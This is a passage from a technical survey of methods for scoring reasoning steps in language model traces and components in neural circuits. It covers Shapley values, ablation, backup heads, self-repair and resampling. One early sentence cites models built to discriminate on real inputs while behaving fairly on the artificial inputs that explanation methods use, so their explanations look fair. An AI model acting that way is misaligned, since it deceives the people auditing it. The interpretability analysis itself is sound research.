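Critics of the Shapley value object mainly to its use of every context. Every context size carries the same total weight, so in a trace of 144 sentences, half the weight in each sentence's average falls on contexts that contain fewer than half of the other sentences. Many of these contexts are fragments that refer to calculations the reader can't see.

Kumar and colleagues describe the same difficulty using a model with three inputs, one of which is the product of the other two. To score the inputs separately, a researcher has to vary the product while holding its factors fixed. The model never saw such cases in training, so its response to them may have little to do with how it handles real ones. They cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so the explanations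 looked fair.

The alternative is to fill in what is missing with something plausible given what remains. But Kumar and colleagues show that a feature the model doesn't use can then get credit for predicting one that it does use. In a trace, this means having a model write replacements for the missing steps, and it may write the deleted content again.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that some sets of features should not count at all. Nikankin and colleagues' search applies a similar restriction to traces by rejecting shortened texts that the model would be very unlikely to write. A researcher who restricts the Shapley value in the same way has to decide how to weight the remaining sets. Unlikely texts are a milder problem for leave-one-out because it removes only one step at a time, but for the same reason it misses steps that back each other up.

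A related criticism is that Shapley values may score steps that don't matter above steps that do. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives examples of this with input features, calling a feature irrelevant if no irreducible explanation of the prediction includes it. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

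This can't happen to a trace if v is always 0 or 1 and adding a step never lowers v. If a step gets the credit in some order, the steps before it are insufficient alone but sufficient once it is added, so it must belong to an irreducible set. Conversely, every member of an irreducible set gets the credit in any order that starts with the other members and then adds it. So a step scores above 0 exactly when it belongs to at least one irreducible set.

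The guarantee no longer holds when steps can do harm. Suppose we replace D with the two sentences about yesterday's rolls, one adding 2 rolls and the other subtracting them. The reader gets the answer only if it sees both sentences or neither.

| Step | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| A | 1/10 |
| B | 1/10 |
| C | 13/30 |
| "Add 2 rolls left over from yesterday" | 11/60 |
| "Take those 2 away again" | 11/60 |

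The reader does not need the last two sentences, yet each scores nearly twice as much as A or B. Real traces contain false starts and corrections, so a step may have a positive Shapley value only because it cancelled the harm done by another step, not because it helped the model find the answer.

### Steps that depend on earlier steps

Ordinary Shapley values weight every order equally, even though some steps in a trace depend on others. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye et al., 2019) addresses this by dropping the symmetry axiom and letting the user choose a weight for each order. A step's score is the weighted average of what it adds in each order. The other three axioms still hold, and equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value.

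The user doesn't need a complete causal account. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a user who knows only one cause can put it first and leave the rest in random order. The software package *shapr* (2025) accepts a partial order, in which the user ranks groups of features and gives the features within each group equal rank.

In the baker's trace with E, we might allow only the orders that put E after the steps it summarises. E then scores 0, and A, B and C get 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, as they would without E. If we put E first instead, it scores 1 and the others score 0. Frye and colleagues describe both approaches; the first favours distant causes and the second immediate ones. Both make sense for a trace, since a researcher may want to know either where the answer came from or which text the reader would copy it from.

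Using only the order in which the model wrote the steps requires no further assumptions, but it gives all the credit to the step that completes the solution. Zhao and colleagues' method has the same weakness.

Causal order doesn't fully prevent dilution either. Kumar and colleagues write that a redundant feature that descends from another will score 0 and leave the remaining scores unchanged, but this is true only for some weightings of the orders. Suppose B is a check on A, so we allow only the orders A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. With equal weights, B scores 0, A scores 1/3 and C scores 2/3. Without B in the trace, A and C would score 1/2 each. B gets no credit but still shifts some from A to C, unless we give half of the total weight to the order C, A, B. This example supports Kumar and colleagues' broader objection that the scores are sensitive to how much the user happens to know.

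### Equal scores, different behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a feature's score alone is enough to tell how the model would respond to a change in that feature, such as whether the output would rise or fall. They treat this as a statistical test that has to work for every model under consideration. They prove that no such test is guaranteed to beat random guessing when the scores come from a method that is complete (the scores add up to the total) and linear (if the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function).

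Their introduction gives a practical example. Researchers had concluded from Shapley values near 0 that certain eligibility rules for a clinical trial had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on eight standard datasets and found that they could fail in ordinary cases too.

The theorem assumes inputs that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values. A step that we either keep or delete has only two, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. But the same problem appears in a small example. Suppose we always keep C, and compare a reader that needs either A or B with one that needs both. A and B have Shapley values of 1/2 for both readers. Deleting only A changes nothing for the first reader but makes the second one fail,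 so we can't tell from A's Shapley value alone what deleting A will do.

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that it is meant to divide credit, not to predict the effect of a single deletion, and that an equal division is reasonable in both cases. This is a good defence of the score, but it doesn't justify the common practice of treating a step with a low value as safe to delete. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model on the cases that answer it. Under this approach, a researcher who wants to know whether a particular step can be removed would delete that step and run the model without it.

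### The cost of sampling

Because an exact calculation needs v for 2ⁿ sets, researchers usually estimate Shapley values from random orders. Li, Zhao and Huai (2026), in *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models*, use a standard inequality to bound the error. If M is the number of orders and δ is the chance we accept of being wrong about any step, no score is off by more than

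2 √( ln(2n/δ) / 2M ).

For a trace of 144 sentences, keeping the chance of an error above 0.1 to 5% requires 1,732 orders, or about 250,000 evaluations of v. An error of 0.1 is too large to be useful, because the scores add up to at most 1 and so average no more than 0.007 per sentence. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 25 million evaluations.

The bound is for the worst case, and researchers can often do much better. If v is 0 or 1 and adding a step never lowers it, each order has a single point at which the reader starts to succeed. Binary search finds that point in 8 evaluations for 144 sentences, instead of 144. A thousand orders would then take 8,000 evaluations, fewer than a full greedy search may need. With that many orders, the estimate for a sentence with a true score of 0.007 would fall between about 0.004 and 0.010 in two cases out of three.

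When repeated statements split the credit, each one's share can be too small to detect from a few random orders. If a trace states the total ten times and any one statement is enough, each has about a 35% chance of getting no credit in ten random orders. It would then look the same as an irrelevant remark.

Models whose answers vary between runs add another source of error. Naudot and colleagues point out that the same set of features appears twice in the calculation, once after one feature joins and again before the next one joins. If the researcher runs the model separately each time, the two results may differ, and then the scores no longer add up to the total. Storing the first result and reusing it makes the scores add up again, a property called efficiency, and saves time. It also hides how variable the model is, because the scores then depend on a single answer for each set, which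 may be unrepresentative.

They also tried a method that needs fewer evaluations, using lists of symptoms in a medical prompt. It calculates Shapley values within a small window of neighbouring features, keeps everything outside the window, and averages the results as the window moves. With a window of three, a 144-sentence trace would take at most 1,136 evaluations. But the scores depend on where the backups are. With a window of two, the baker's trace gives A a score of 1/2 and B only 1/4, although they do the same job. If the model had written C between them, both would score 0, as in leave-one-out. Since models often check their work long after doing it, windows would miss many of the backups in real traces.

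### Shapley values for instructions, examples and training data

The studies closest to scoring reasoning steps with Shapley values mostly score other kinds of text. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores blocks of written instructions from "skills", which are files that an AI agent loads to help it with a particular kind of task. A person wrote or edited each file beforehand, so the blocks are not reasoning that the model generated while solving the problem.

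Liu and colleagues chose three skills with 9, 10 and 11 blocks, for factory scheduling, writing offer letters and parsing dialogue. These were short enough to test every subset of blocks (512, 1,024 and 2,048 versions). They ran each version on three test cases and used the success rate as v. Leave-one-out produced many ties, while the Shapley values distinguished the blocks. One high-scoring block (0.116) contained instructions on when to consider moving a job to another machine. A low-scoring one (−0.019) contained an explanation of why a formatting problem occurs in Word documents.

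The ties are weaker evidence of redundancy than they appear. With three test cases, a success rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a leave-one-out score has at most four possible values when the full skill always succeeds. Some of the ten blocks would therefore have to tie even if no block could compensate for the loss of another. A Shapley value averages hundreds of differences in success rate, so ties are much less likely.

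Liu and colleagues also removed the blocks that each method ranked highest and found that success fell fastest with the Shapley ranking. They measured success after each removal as the average over all subsets that lacked the removed blocks, not by deleting those blocks from the full skill. For the first block removed, the drop is exactly half of what that block adds on average across all subsets of the others. The Shapley value is also an average of what a block adds, with slightly different weights, so this test favours the Shapley ranking.

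Liu and colleagues' sampling method is more promising. It tests versions that differ by one block from those already tested, so each new run provides several comparisons. In a trial with 10 blocks and 99 runs, this gave 206 comparisons, while random orders gave 115 distinct ones. The method also had a lower error than its competitors for the same number of runs, although Liu and colleagues describe its estimates as biased and mainly useful for ranking.

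*SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) scores mathematical expressions in the worked examples that a researcher puts in the prompt to show the model how to reason, so these expressions aren't steps the model generated. The paper assumes that expressions rarely duplicate each other, which may be reasonable for short textbook solutions but would be a poor assumption for long traces in which the model checks its own work.

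They estimate each expression's score by sampling up to *m* subsets of every size. In a test with eight expressions, the error was 62% with 5 samples per size, 45% with 15, 12% with 25, and 0% with 35, which covers every subset. Sampling saves little here because eight expressions have only 256 subsets, and even 5 samples per size for each expression would reach about 210 of them. It would save much more on longer texts, but we can't tell from this test how accurate the estimates would be.

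Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, the number of expressions with positive scores correlated with accuracy at 0.51, 0.33 and 0.31 for the three models. The total number of expressions correlated with accuracy at 0.14, −0.14 and −0.10. Individual correlations ranged from −0.63 to 0.82. The published value function multiplies the average log probability of the answer by 1 if the answer is correct and by 0 if it is wrong. Log probabilities are never positive, so the formula as written gives wrong answers a higher value than correct ones. Xin and colleagues also call the quantity "logits", so their software may use a different scale.

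Li, Zhao and Huai score the reasoning steps in training examples. For each set of steps, v depends on a model trained on only those steps. The model produces a small collection of answers with reasoning, and v is 1 if at least one answer is correct and has valid reasoning. The scores therefore describe what the model learned from, and a step could matter a great deal in training but have no counterpart in the trace the model later writes. Li, Zhao and Huai blur this distinction when they attribute their result to steps within the model's generation process.

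The experiments used questions about images of simple objects and two models that can read images. The highest-scoring step averaged 0.74 for the first model and 0.59 for the second, while randomly chosen steps averaged 0.02 or less. The selected steps were sufficient in seven of eight trials for the first model and six of eight for the second, and random steps never were. The experiments didn't compare the method with leave-one-out or any other score.

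Their guarantee depends on an assumption that can fail when steps are redundant. The method takes the highest-scoring steps until their scores, reduced to allow for sampling error, add up to a target (0.5 in these experiments). With the exact scores in the baker's trace, it would stop after C, which scores 2/3, and the reader would fail. The proof assumes that deleting a group of steps lowers the reader's performance by no more than the sum of their Shapley values, plus an error term. Deleting A and B lowers it by 1, but their scores add up to only 1/3, so the error term would have to be at least 2/3, which leaves the theorem correct but with almost no guarantee.

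### Measuring redundancy without deleting anything

*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) scores model-generated steps without deleting any, by measuring how much information each step's text gives about the answer. Partial information decomposition divides the information that two sources give about a third quantity into redundant information, which both sources give, unique information, which only one gives, and synergistic information, which is available only from the two together. A and B in the baker's trace would be redundant. If the number of burnt rolls varied too, the total and the number to subtract would be largely synergistic.

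Halder and colleagues compare each step with the text before it. They take the larger of the step's unique part and the synergistic part, multiply it by a constant of at least 1, and call the step repetitive if the redundant part is larger than the result.

These quantities describe how texts and answers vary together, so a single trace isn't enough to estimate them. Halder and colleagues have a language model rewrite each problem and its trace with different numbers, up to 50 times. They convert each piece of text to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sort these lists into 10 clusters, and count how often each combination of clusters occurs. With 10 clusters each for the earlier text, the step and the answer, there are 1,000 possible combinations but at most about 50 examples, so the estimates are likely to be rough.

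The measure was right 61.9% of the time on about 750 problems where annotators had marked redundant steps, compared with 51.6% for a measure of text similarity and 48.4% for one based on how much information each step added. A researcher using it would still get many wrong labels. The number of repetitive steps also correlated strongly with the length of the trace (0.95 for R1-Distill-32B on GSM8K). Some of that correlation is automatic, because a trace with more steps has more chances to contain repetitive ones.

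The method also has trouble with calculation. In one test problem, someone has *x* pencils, gives away half, and then gives away three-fifths of the rest. Only *x* changes between versions. Once a step has stated *x*/2, the answer, *x*/5, is fixed, so by the formal definition no later step can add unique information about it. Yet Halder and colleagues' estimates gave the third step a large unique share, which they attribute to that step containing the answer. The clusters capture only the surface content of the text, so they miss the arithmetic that connects one step to the next. A deletion test would at least show whether the model can do that arithmetic itself.

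## Backup components in neural circuits

Researchers also delete parts of a model's internals, and they found backup components there before most of the work on written reasoning. The models in these studies are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total for each token. After the last layer, the model converts that total into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a particular behaviour. To find one, researchers ablate components, replacing their outputs with zero, an average, or outputs from a different prompt, and measure how the logits change.

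### How ablation exposed the backups

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped a circuit that GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three heads, which they called name movers, copy the name that appears only once, Mary in this case, to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated these heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, made up for most of the loss.

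Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this handover in *Conditional Co-Ablation* by calculating how much each group of heads adds directly to the margin, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's logit.

| | Intact model | Without the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

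The model lost a direct contribution of 2.52, but its margin fell by only 0.28. The eight backups supplied 1.11 of the difference. The other 133 heads supplied slightly more, 1.16, although in the intact model they pushed, on balance, towards the wrong name. (The contributions don't add up exactly to the margin because other parts of the model also affect it.)

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favours networks with spare components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for backups to form, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

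McGrath and colleagues gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as the start of a sentence about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one attention layer or one MLP at a time. They compared each layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with its total effect, which is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let everything after it respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. After they ablated one attention layer, a later one contributed more to the logit, and late MLPs, which normally lower the logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues named the increased contribution from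 later attention layers the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew its heads.

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads while models read ordinary text from their training data. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that the model recovers after the head is ablated. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token and ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of models from several families. It was incomplete on average and varied so much from token to token that ablating a head sometimes improved the prediction.

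Some of this recovery doesn't involve a backup. Before computing the logits, the model rescales the running total by its size, a step called LayerNorm. Ablating a head usually shrinks the total, so the rescaling enlarges everything else in it, including other components' support for the same answer. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Some neurons also cancel part of what earlier heads contribute. If a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. A few neurons account for much of this effect on any one prompt, but they differ between prompts.

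Rushing and Nanda also doubt that the backup name movers are really spares. These heads sometimes move names in ordinary text, and they did so in the original task when given the input that the name movers normally receive. One possible explanation is that the running total serves as a draft answer and each layer corrects the errors that remain in it, so a later head has little to do if an earlier head has already corrected them. Rushing and Nanda call this speculative, and note that heads with more basic functions, such as copying repeated sequences, don't seem to have backups.

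### What single ablations miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers should expect to miss redundant causes, because nearly all their causal methods rely on the but-for test. A method that keeps only components with a large enough effect will discard both members of a redundant pair. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, circuits will tend to leave out those kinds, so we can't treat these omissions as a small, uniform reduction in coverage.

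Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption, and says that simple ablations would find the primary head but not its backup. But they would find the primary head only if the backup is imperfect, since a perfect backup would hide the loss. The backups in GPT-2 small are close to perfect. When the three name movers are ablated one at a time, the drops in the margin add up to only 0.30, out of 2.57. The name movers stand out much more for what they add directly to the logits than for the effect of removing them.

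Mueller concedes that when several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so ablating any one of them has a measurable effect. In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstration in a large language model of components that were all active at once and each sufficient alone. Such cases would also be harder to find than preemption, where researchers can ablate the components they already know about and see which others begin to matter. With simultaneous causes, they may have to search through sets of components. Mueller also recommends activating a component where it would normally be inactive and checking whether the behaviour appears.

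### Noising and denoising

Researchers usually run these tests on a pair of prompts. The clean prompt might be the sentence about Mary and John. In the corrupted prompt, Alice gives the drink, so Mary is no longer the obvious answer. In noising, they run the model on the clean prompt, replace one component's output with its output from the corrupted prompt, and check whether the answer gets worse. In denoising, they run the model on the corrupted prompt, restore one component's clean output, and check whether the original answer returns.

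*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses logic gates to explain what each test can detect. Suppose a component has two inputs, X and Y, which are both on for the clean prompt and both off for the corrupted one. The component acts as an AND gate if it is active only when both inputs are on, and as an OR gate if it is active when at least one is on.

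| | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run (X and Y on) | 1 | 1 |
| Noising X (only Y on) | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted run (X and Y off) | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising X (only X on) | 0 | 1 |

Noising X turns off the AND gate but leaves the OR gate on, because Y is still there. Denoising X turns on the OR gate but not the AND gate, because Y is still missing. The same is true of Y, so noising one input at a time finds both inputs to an AND gate and neither input to an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse.

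A greedy search does a little better. It keeps one member of an OR gate with noising, just as greedy deletion keeps one of the two totals in the baker's trace, and one member of an AND gate with denoising. If adding components never does harm, greedy noising therefore returns a minimal sufficient set, and greedy denoising a minimal jointly necessary set.

Chen and colleagues propose using both noising and denoising. They classify a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it and as part of an OR gate if only denoising does. They treat the contribution of a connection found by both tests as simply adding to the others. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, the AND gates mostly combined heads with different functions, and the OR gates mostly combined heads with the same function, as we would expect of backups.

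Using both tests also made the results more consistent across random seeds. With the greedy method ACDC and circuits of 5,000 connections, two noising circuits from different seeds differed by an average of 127 more connections than two circuits from the combined method. The labels are less reliable because they depend on the noising and denoising searches being equally strict. Chen and colleagues try to ensure this by giving both circuits the same number of connections, but if one search is stricter, some simple additive connections will look like gates.

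Their analysis also assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output. This does not hold for the baker's trace, where the reader needs C (the instruction to subtract) and either A or B (the two calculations of the total). Deleting single steps from the full trace finds only C. Restoring single steps to an empty trace finds nothing, because no step is enough alone. Both tests miss A and B, so to find them we would have to restore each one to a trace that already contains C.

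### Ablating heads after the primary heads are gone

Gong and colleagues make this dependence on context part of their score. They start with a set S of known primary heads and ablate every other head twice, once with S in place and once with S removed. The score for head *u* is

score(*u*) = E(effect of *u* with S removed) − E(effect of *u* with S in place).

Here E measures how much ablating *u* changes the model's output, as the variance of the logit changes across all possible next tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. A head whose ablation changes the output by the same amount in both conditions scores 0, however large that change is.

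We can apply the same idea to the baker's trace by treating A as the primary step and measuring the effect of each deletion by the drop in v. Deleting B has no effect while A is present but makes the reader fail once A is gone, so B scores 1. C is necessary with or without A, and D is unnecessary either way, so both score 0.

In GPT-2 small, the backups matter far more when the name movers are missing.

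| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Effect of ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group of heads alone lowers the margin only slightly, but removing both lowers it by nearly twice the sum of the separate effects. Even then, about half of the original margin of 2.57 remains, so these eleven heads can't be the only ones that support the answer.

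Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 other heads by their score and checked how well the ranking identified the eight documented backups. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, was 0.941, although only four of the top eight heads were documented backups. The best standard attribution method on the intact model reached 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the name movers were removed, without subtracting their earlier effect, reached 0.758. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage instead of the name movers, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the score depends on which heads are missing as well as on the amount of damage.

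The intact model contains some evidence about the backups. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely their output strength rose and fell with that of the name movers, and this ranking reached 0.93 without any ablation. Their proof that intact-model scores can fail covers only scores computed for each head separately, so it doesn't rule out this kind of comparison. But when they ablated the top eight heads from each ranking along with the name movers, ablating the heads chosen by their own score came closer to reproducing the effect of ablating the documented backups.

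This evaluation could be circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set of five heads using only measurements from the intact model, mainly whether a head attends to the right name and copies it but contributes little. Their score identified these heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablations.

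They also tested whether the backups' response causes the recovery. After ablating the name movers, they held the eight backups at their original outputs so that these heads could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups must have changed their outputs in a way that helped preserve the answer.

The case for the new score depends mostly on one circuit in one small model, because the evidence from other circuits is weaker. The score correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four types of primary head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also used the score to choose ten heads in each of eight other models, and ablated them along with four primary heads that help the model continue repeated sequences. In all eight models, this did more damage than ablating the same four primary heads with ten random heads. Averaged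 across model families, the heads chosen by the score did 6.7 times as much damage as the random heads, but those chosen by an ordinary attribution method on the intact model did 6.9 times as much.

Like pair deletions, the method can miss backups that themselves have backups, as when the same total is stated three times. In GPT-2 small, each backup seems to provide only part of the compensation, so ablating one of them does at least some damage.

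### Backups or standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like self-repair usually occurs because the later component was already counteracting the primary one in the intact model, and an ablation leaves it less to counteract. Rushing and Nanda had described neurons that behave this way, but Ahmad and colleagues offer this as the general explanation.

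It is hard to tell the two accounts apart by ablating the primary component. Suppose that component adds 1 to the margin.

| | Standing opponent | Dormant backup |
|---|---|---|
| Later component's contribution, intact model | −0.7 | 0 |
| Later component's contribution, primary ablated | 0 | +0.7 |
| Margin, intact model | 0.3 | 1 |
| Margin, primary ablated | 0 | 0.7 |
| Fall in the margin | 0.3 | 0.3 |

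In both cases, the margin falls by 0.3 and the later component's contribution rises by 0.7.

Ahmad and colleagues tested their account on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the claimed fact, and then set the core to a range of values, or doses. A dose λ of +1 is the core's normal value for the statement, −1 is its value for the partner statement, and 0 is halfway between them. At each dose, they measured how much a later component contributed to the correct verdict and fitted a straight line,

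E(λ) = own + γλ.

A component with a negative γ contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. A component with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on. They tested 81 later components, mostly single neurons, selected because their weights affect words related to truth or falsity. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variance at doses in between. Slopes also tended to be steeper when the core's output more closely matched what the later component reads, according to the model's fixed weights (a rank correlation of 0.73). We would expect this if the connection exists before any ablation.

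Their dose scale also shows why the replacement value matters in an ordinary ablation. Suppose a core neuron has a value of 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner. The neutral value is 2, so setting the neuron to 0 is a dose of −2. This pushes the model towards "false" more strongly than the false statement would. Later components then respond to both the push and the missing signal.

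In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues varied two of the name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope (−0.89, seven times the next) belonged to a head that other researchers already knew suppresses whatever word the model is about to produce.

Ahmad and colleagues treat the straight line as evidence against backups that switch on, since the line would then stay flat until the primary signal fell below some level. Gong and colleagues' results also show no sign of a threshold. When they weakened the name movers in four equal stages, the average damage from ablating a backup rose almost perfectly evenly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. But both sets of results are averages over many prompts. If a backup switched on at a different level for each prompt, the average could still rise smoothly.

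A negative slope doesn't show that a component opposes the answer, either. Its contribution in the intact model is own + γ, which is positive whenever own is larger than |γ|. Such a component helps when the primary component is working and helps more when it isn't, so most people would call it a backup. To tell the accounts apart, we also have to know whether the component was helping or hurting before the ablation.

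By that standard, GPT-2 small seems to contain both. The eight backups added 0.57 to the margin while the name movers were intact, so as a group they were not opponents. The other 133 heads subtracted 0.77 from it and supplied roughly half of the compensation, which fits the idea of released opposition. The four neurons that Ahmad and colleagues present as their main examples also fit this idea, since all four worked against the correct verdict in the intact models. According to the fitted lines, they would still do so at a dose of 0 and would begin to help only after the core had started pushing towards the wrong verdict.

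Ablating the later component can also distinguish the accounts. Removing a standing opponent improves the answer in the intact model but has no effect once the primary component is gone. Removing a dormant backup has no effect in the intact model but harms the answer once the primary is gone. Gong and colleagues' score would therefore be negative for a pure opponent and positive for a pure backup. Ranking heads by how much their direct contribution rises would not distinguish the two, and when Gong and colleagues tried this, the top eight repeatedly included a head known to push against the correct name.

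The two studies still disagree about particular heads. Gong and colleagues' clearest example of a dormant backup is a head whose direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues couldn't distinguish the same head's slope from zero. The results may differ because Ahmad and colleagues varied two name movers while Gong and colleagues set all three to zero, and because the studies measured contributions differently. A better test would use the same range of doses in both studies and record, for each head on each prompt, whether its contribution starts above or below zero and whether it changes steadily or suddenly.

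### From heads to written steps

Redundancy works the same way in heads and in written steps, so deleting one part and rescoring the others should work for traces too. The theatre trace counts the seats in two ways, one using steps A and B and the other using C, D and E. If we delete A and then test each remaining step, the reader fails when we also delete C, D or E, but not when we also delete B. This extra round of deletions therefore identifies every step in the second count. In a trace of 144 sentences, it would take 143 more evaluations for each starting step.

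But a written step can't respond to a deletion as a head can. A head computes its output from what the earlier layers produce, so ablating an earlier layer can change that output. If we delete A from the baker's finished trace, B still reads "12 + 12 + 12 = 36", and only the model's use of B can change. Deleting a step and forcing an answer is more like ablating a head while holding the later heads at their original outputs. For the same reason, a written correction doesn't weaken when the mistake it corrects is deleted. If we delete the sentence that adds yesterday's 2 rolls, the next sentence still subtracts 2, whereas a counterweight neuron would subtract less.

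The model that reads the shortened trace is also a neural network, and its components can respond to the deletion. If the model gives the right answer without a step, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model found the same content elsewhere in the trace or worked it out internally.

Only components in later layers can respond when a head is ablated. In a reasoning trace, however, an earlier step can also replace a deleted later one, because the model can draw on all of the remaining text when it answers. If the model writes step A and then a check, B, each is a backup for the other.

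A network has a fixed number of layers, so any component that compensates for an ablation must already be in the network. But a model that continues writing after a reasoning step is deleted can write a new step with the missing content. Since that new step was not in the original trace, no combination of deletions from that trace could have revealed it.

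## Deleted steps that the model writes again

Deleting a step from a finished trace tests whether the remaining text still supports the answer. A researcher may instead want to know whether the model would have reached a different answer, or acted differently, if it had never written the step. A step can matter for one question but not the other.

Suppose the baker's trace opens with a plan, P: "Let's find the total number of rolls first." The model then writes A (3 × 12 = 36) and C (subtract the 5 burnt rolls). If we delete P from the finished trace, the reader still has A and C and gets 31. But without the plan, the model might have subtracted 5 rolls from every tray and answered 21. In contrast, the reader fails if we delete C from the finished trace, but a model that has just calculated the total would almost certainly mention the burnt rolls soon anyway.

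To find out what the model would have done without a step, we need resampling, which lets the model write something else in its place. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) accept that a step like C scores zero with resampling, and argue that this is correct because the step adds nothing to what the model was already likely to do. Their example is a model evaluating a logical expression. The model needs the value of each part, but a strong model will reach the right answer from any point in the trace, so no step changes its chances of getting there.

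### How *Thought Anchors* scores a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues worked with R1-Distill-14B and ten competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem and scored each sentence *rᵢ* in four stages:

1. Cut the trace just before *rᵢ* and let the model write 100 continuations, called rollouts. Each begins with a new sentence, *tᵢ*.
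2. Cut the trace just after *rᵢ* and let the model write 100 more.
3. From the first group, keep only the rollouts in which *tᵢ* differs in meaning from *rᵢ*.
4. Compare the final answers in the two groups.

The third stage matters because the model often writes the same sentence again. If 90 of the 100 replacements repeat *rᵢ*, the comparison is mostly between the sentence and itself. Bogdan and colleagues converted the original sentence and each replacement to vectors that represent their meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. They counted a replacement as different if the similarity was below 0.8, the median for all pairs of original and replacement sentences.

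For the fourth stage, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The score, which they call counterfactual importance, is

importance(*rᵢ*) = D( p(answer | *tᵢ* differs from *rᵢ*) ‖ p(answer | *rᵢ*) ).

If the model is right in 90% of rollouts with the sentence and 50% without it, and its wrong answers are all the same, the score is 0.51. If the sentence makes no difference, the score is 0.

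Du and colleagues object that the KL divergence doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model towards an answer or away from it, and that it can be large when a sentence only makes the model swap one wrong answer for another. They prefer a signed difference, the chance of reaching the trace's own final answer after the sentence minus the chance before it. They add that the similarity filter becomes unreliable when the model nearly always writes the same thing, because few rollouts remain. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, especially when fewer than ten replacements differ.

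### Plans, doubts and calculations

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt (including those that abandoned an earlier approach) had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern. When Bogdan and colleagues instead forced an answer before and after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect. The two results are compatible because a calculation gives the model a number it needs if it must answer immediately, but an earlier plan often makes that calculation almost inevitable.

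One trace shows the difference. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts four binary digits for each of the five digits, giving 20. This is wrong because the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The chance of a correct answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. It rises sharply at sentence 13, which introduces a plan to convert the number to decimal first, although the model has not yet calculated anything. Forced answers don't show that this sentence is important.

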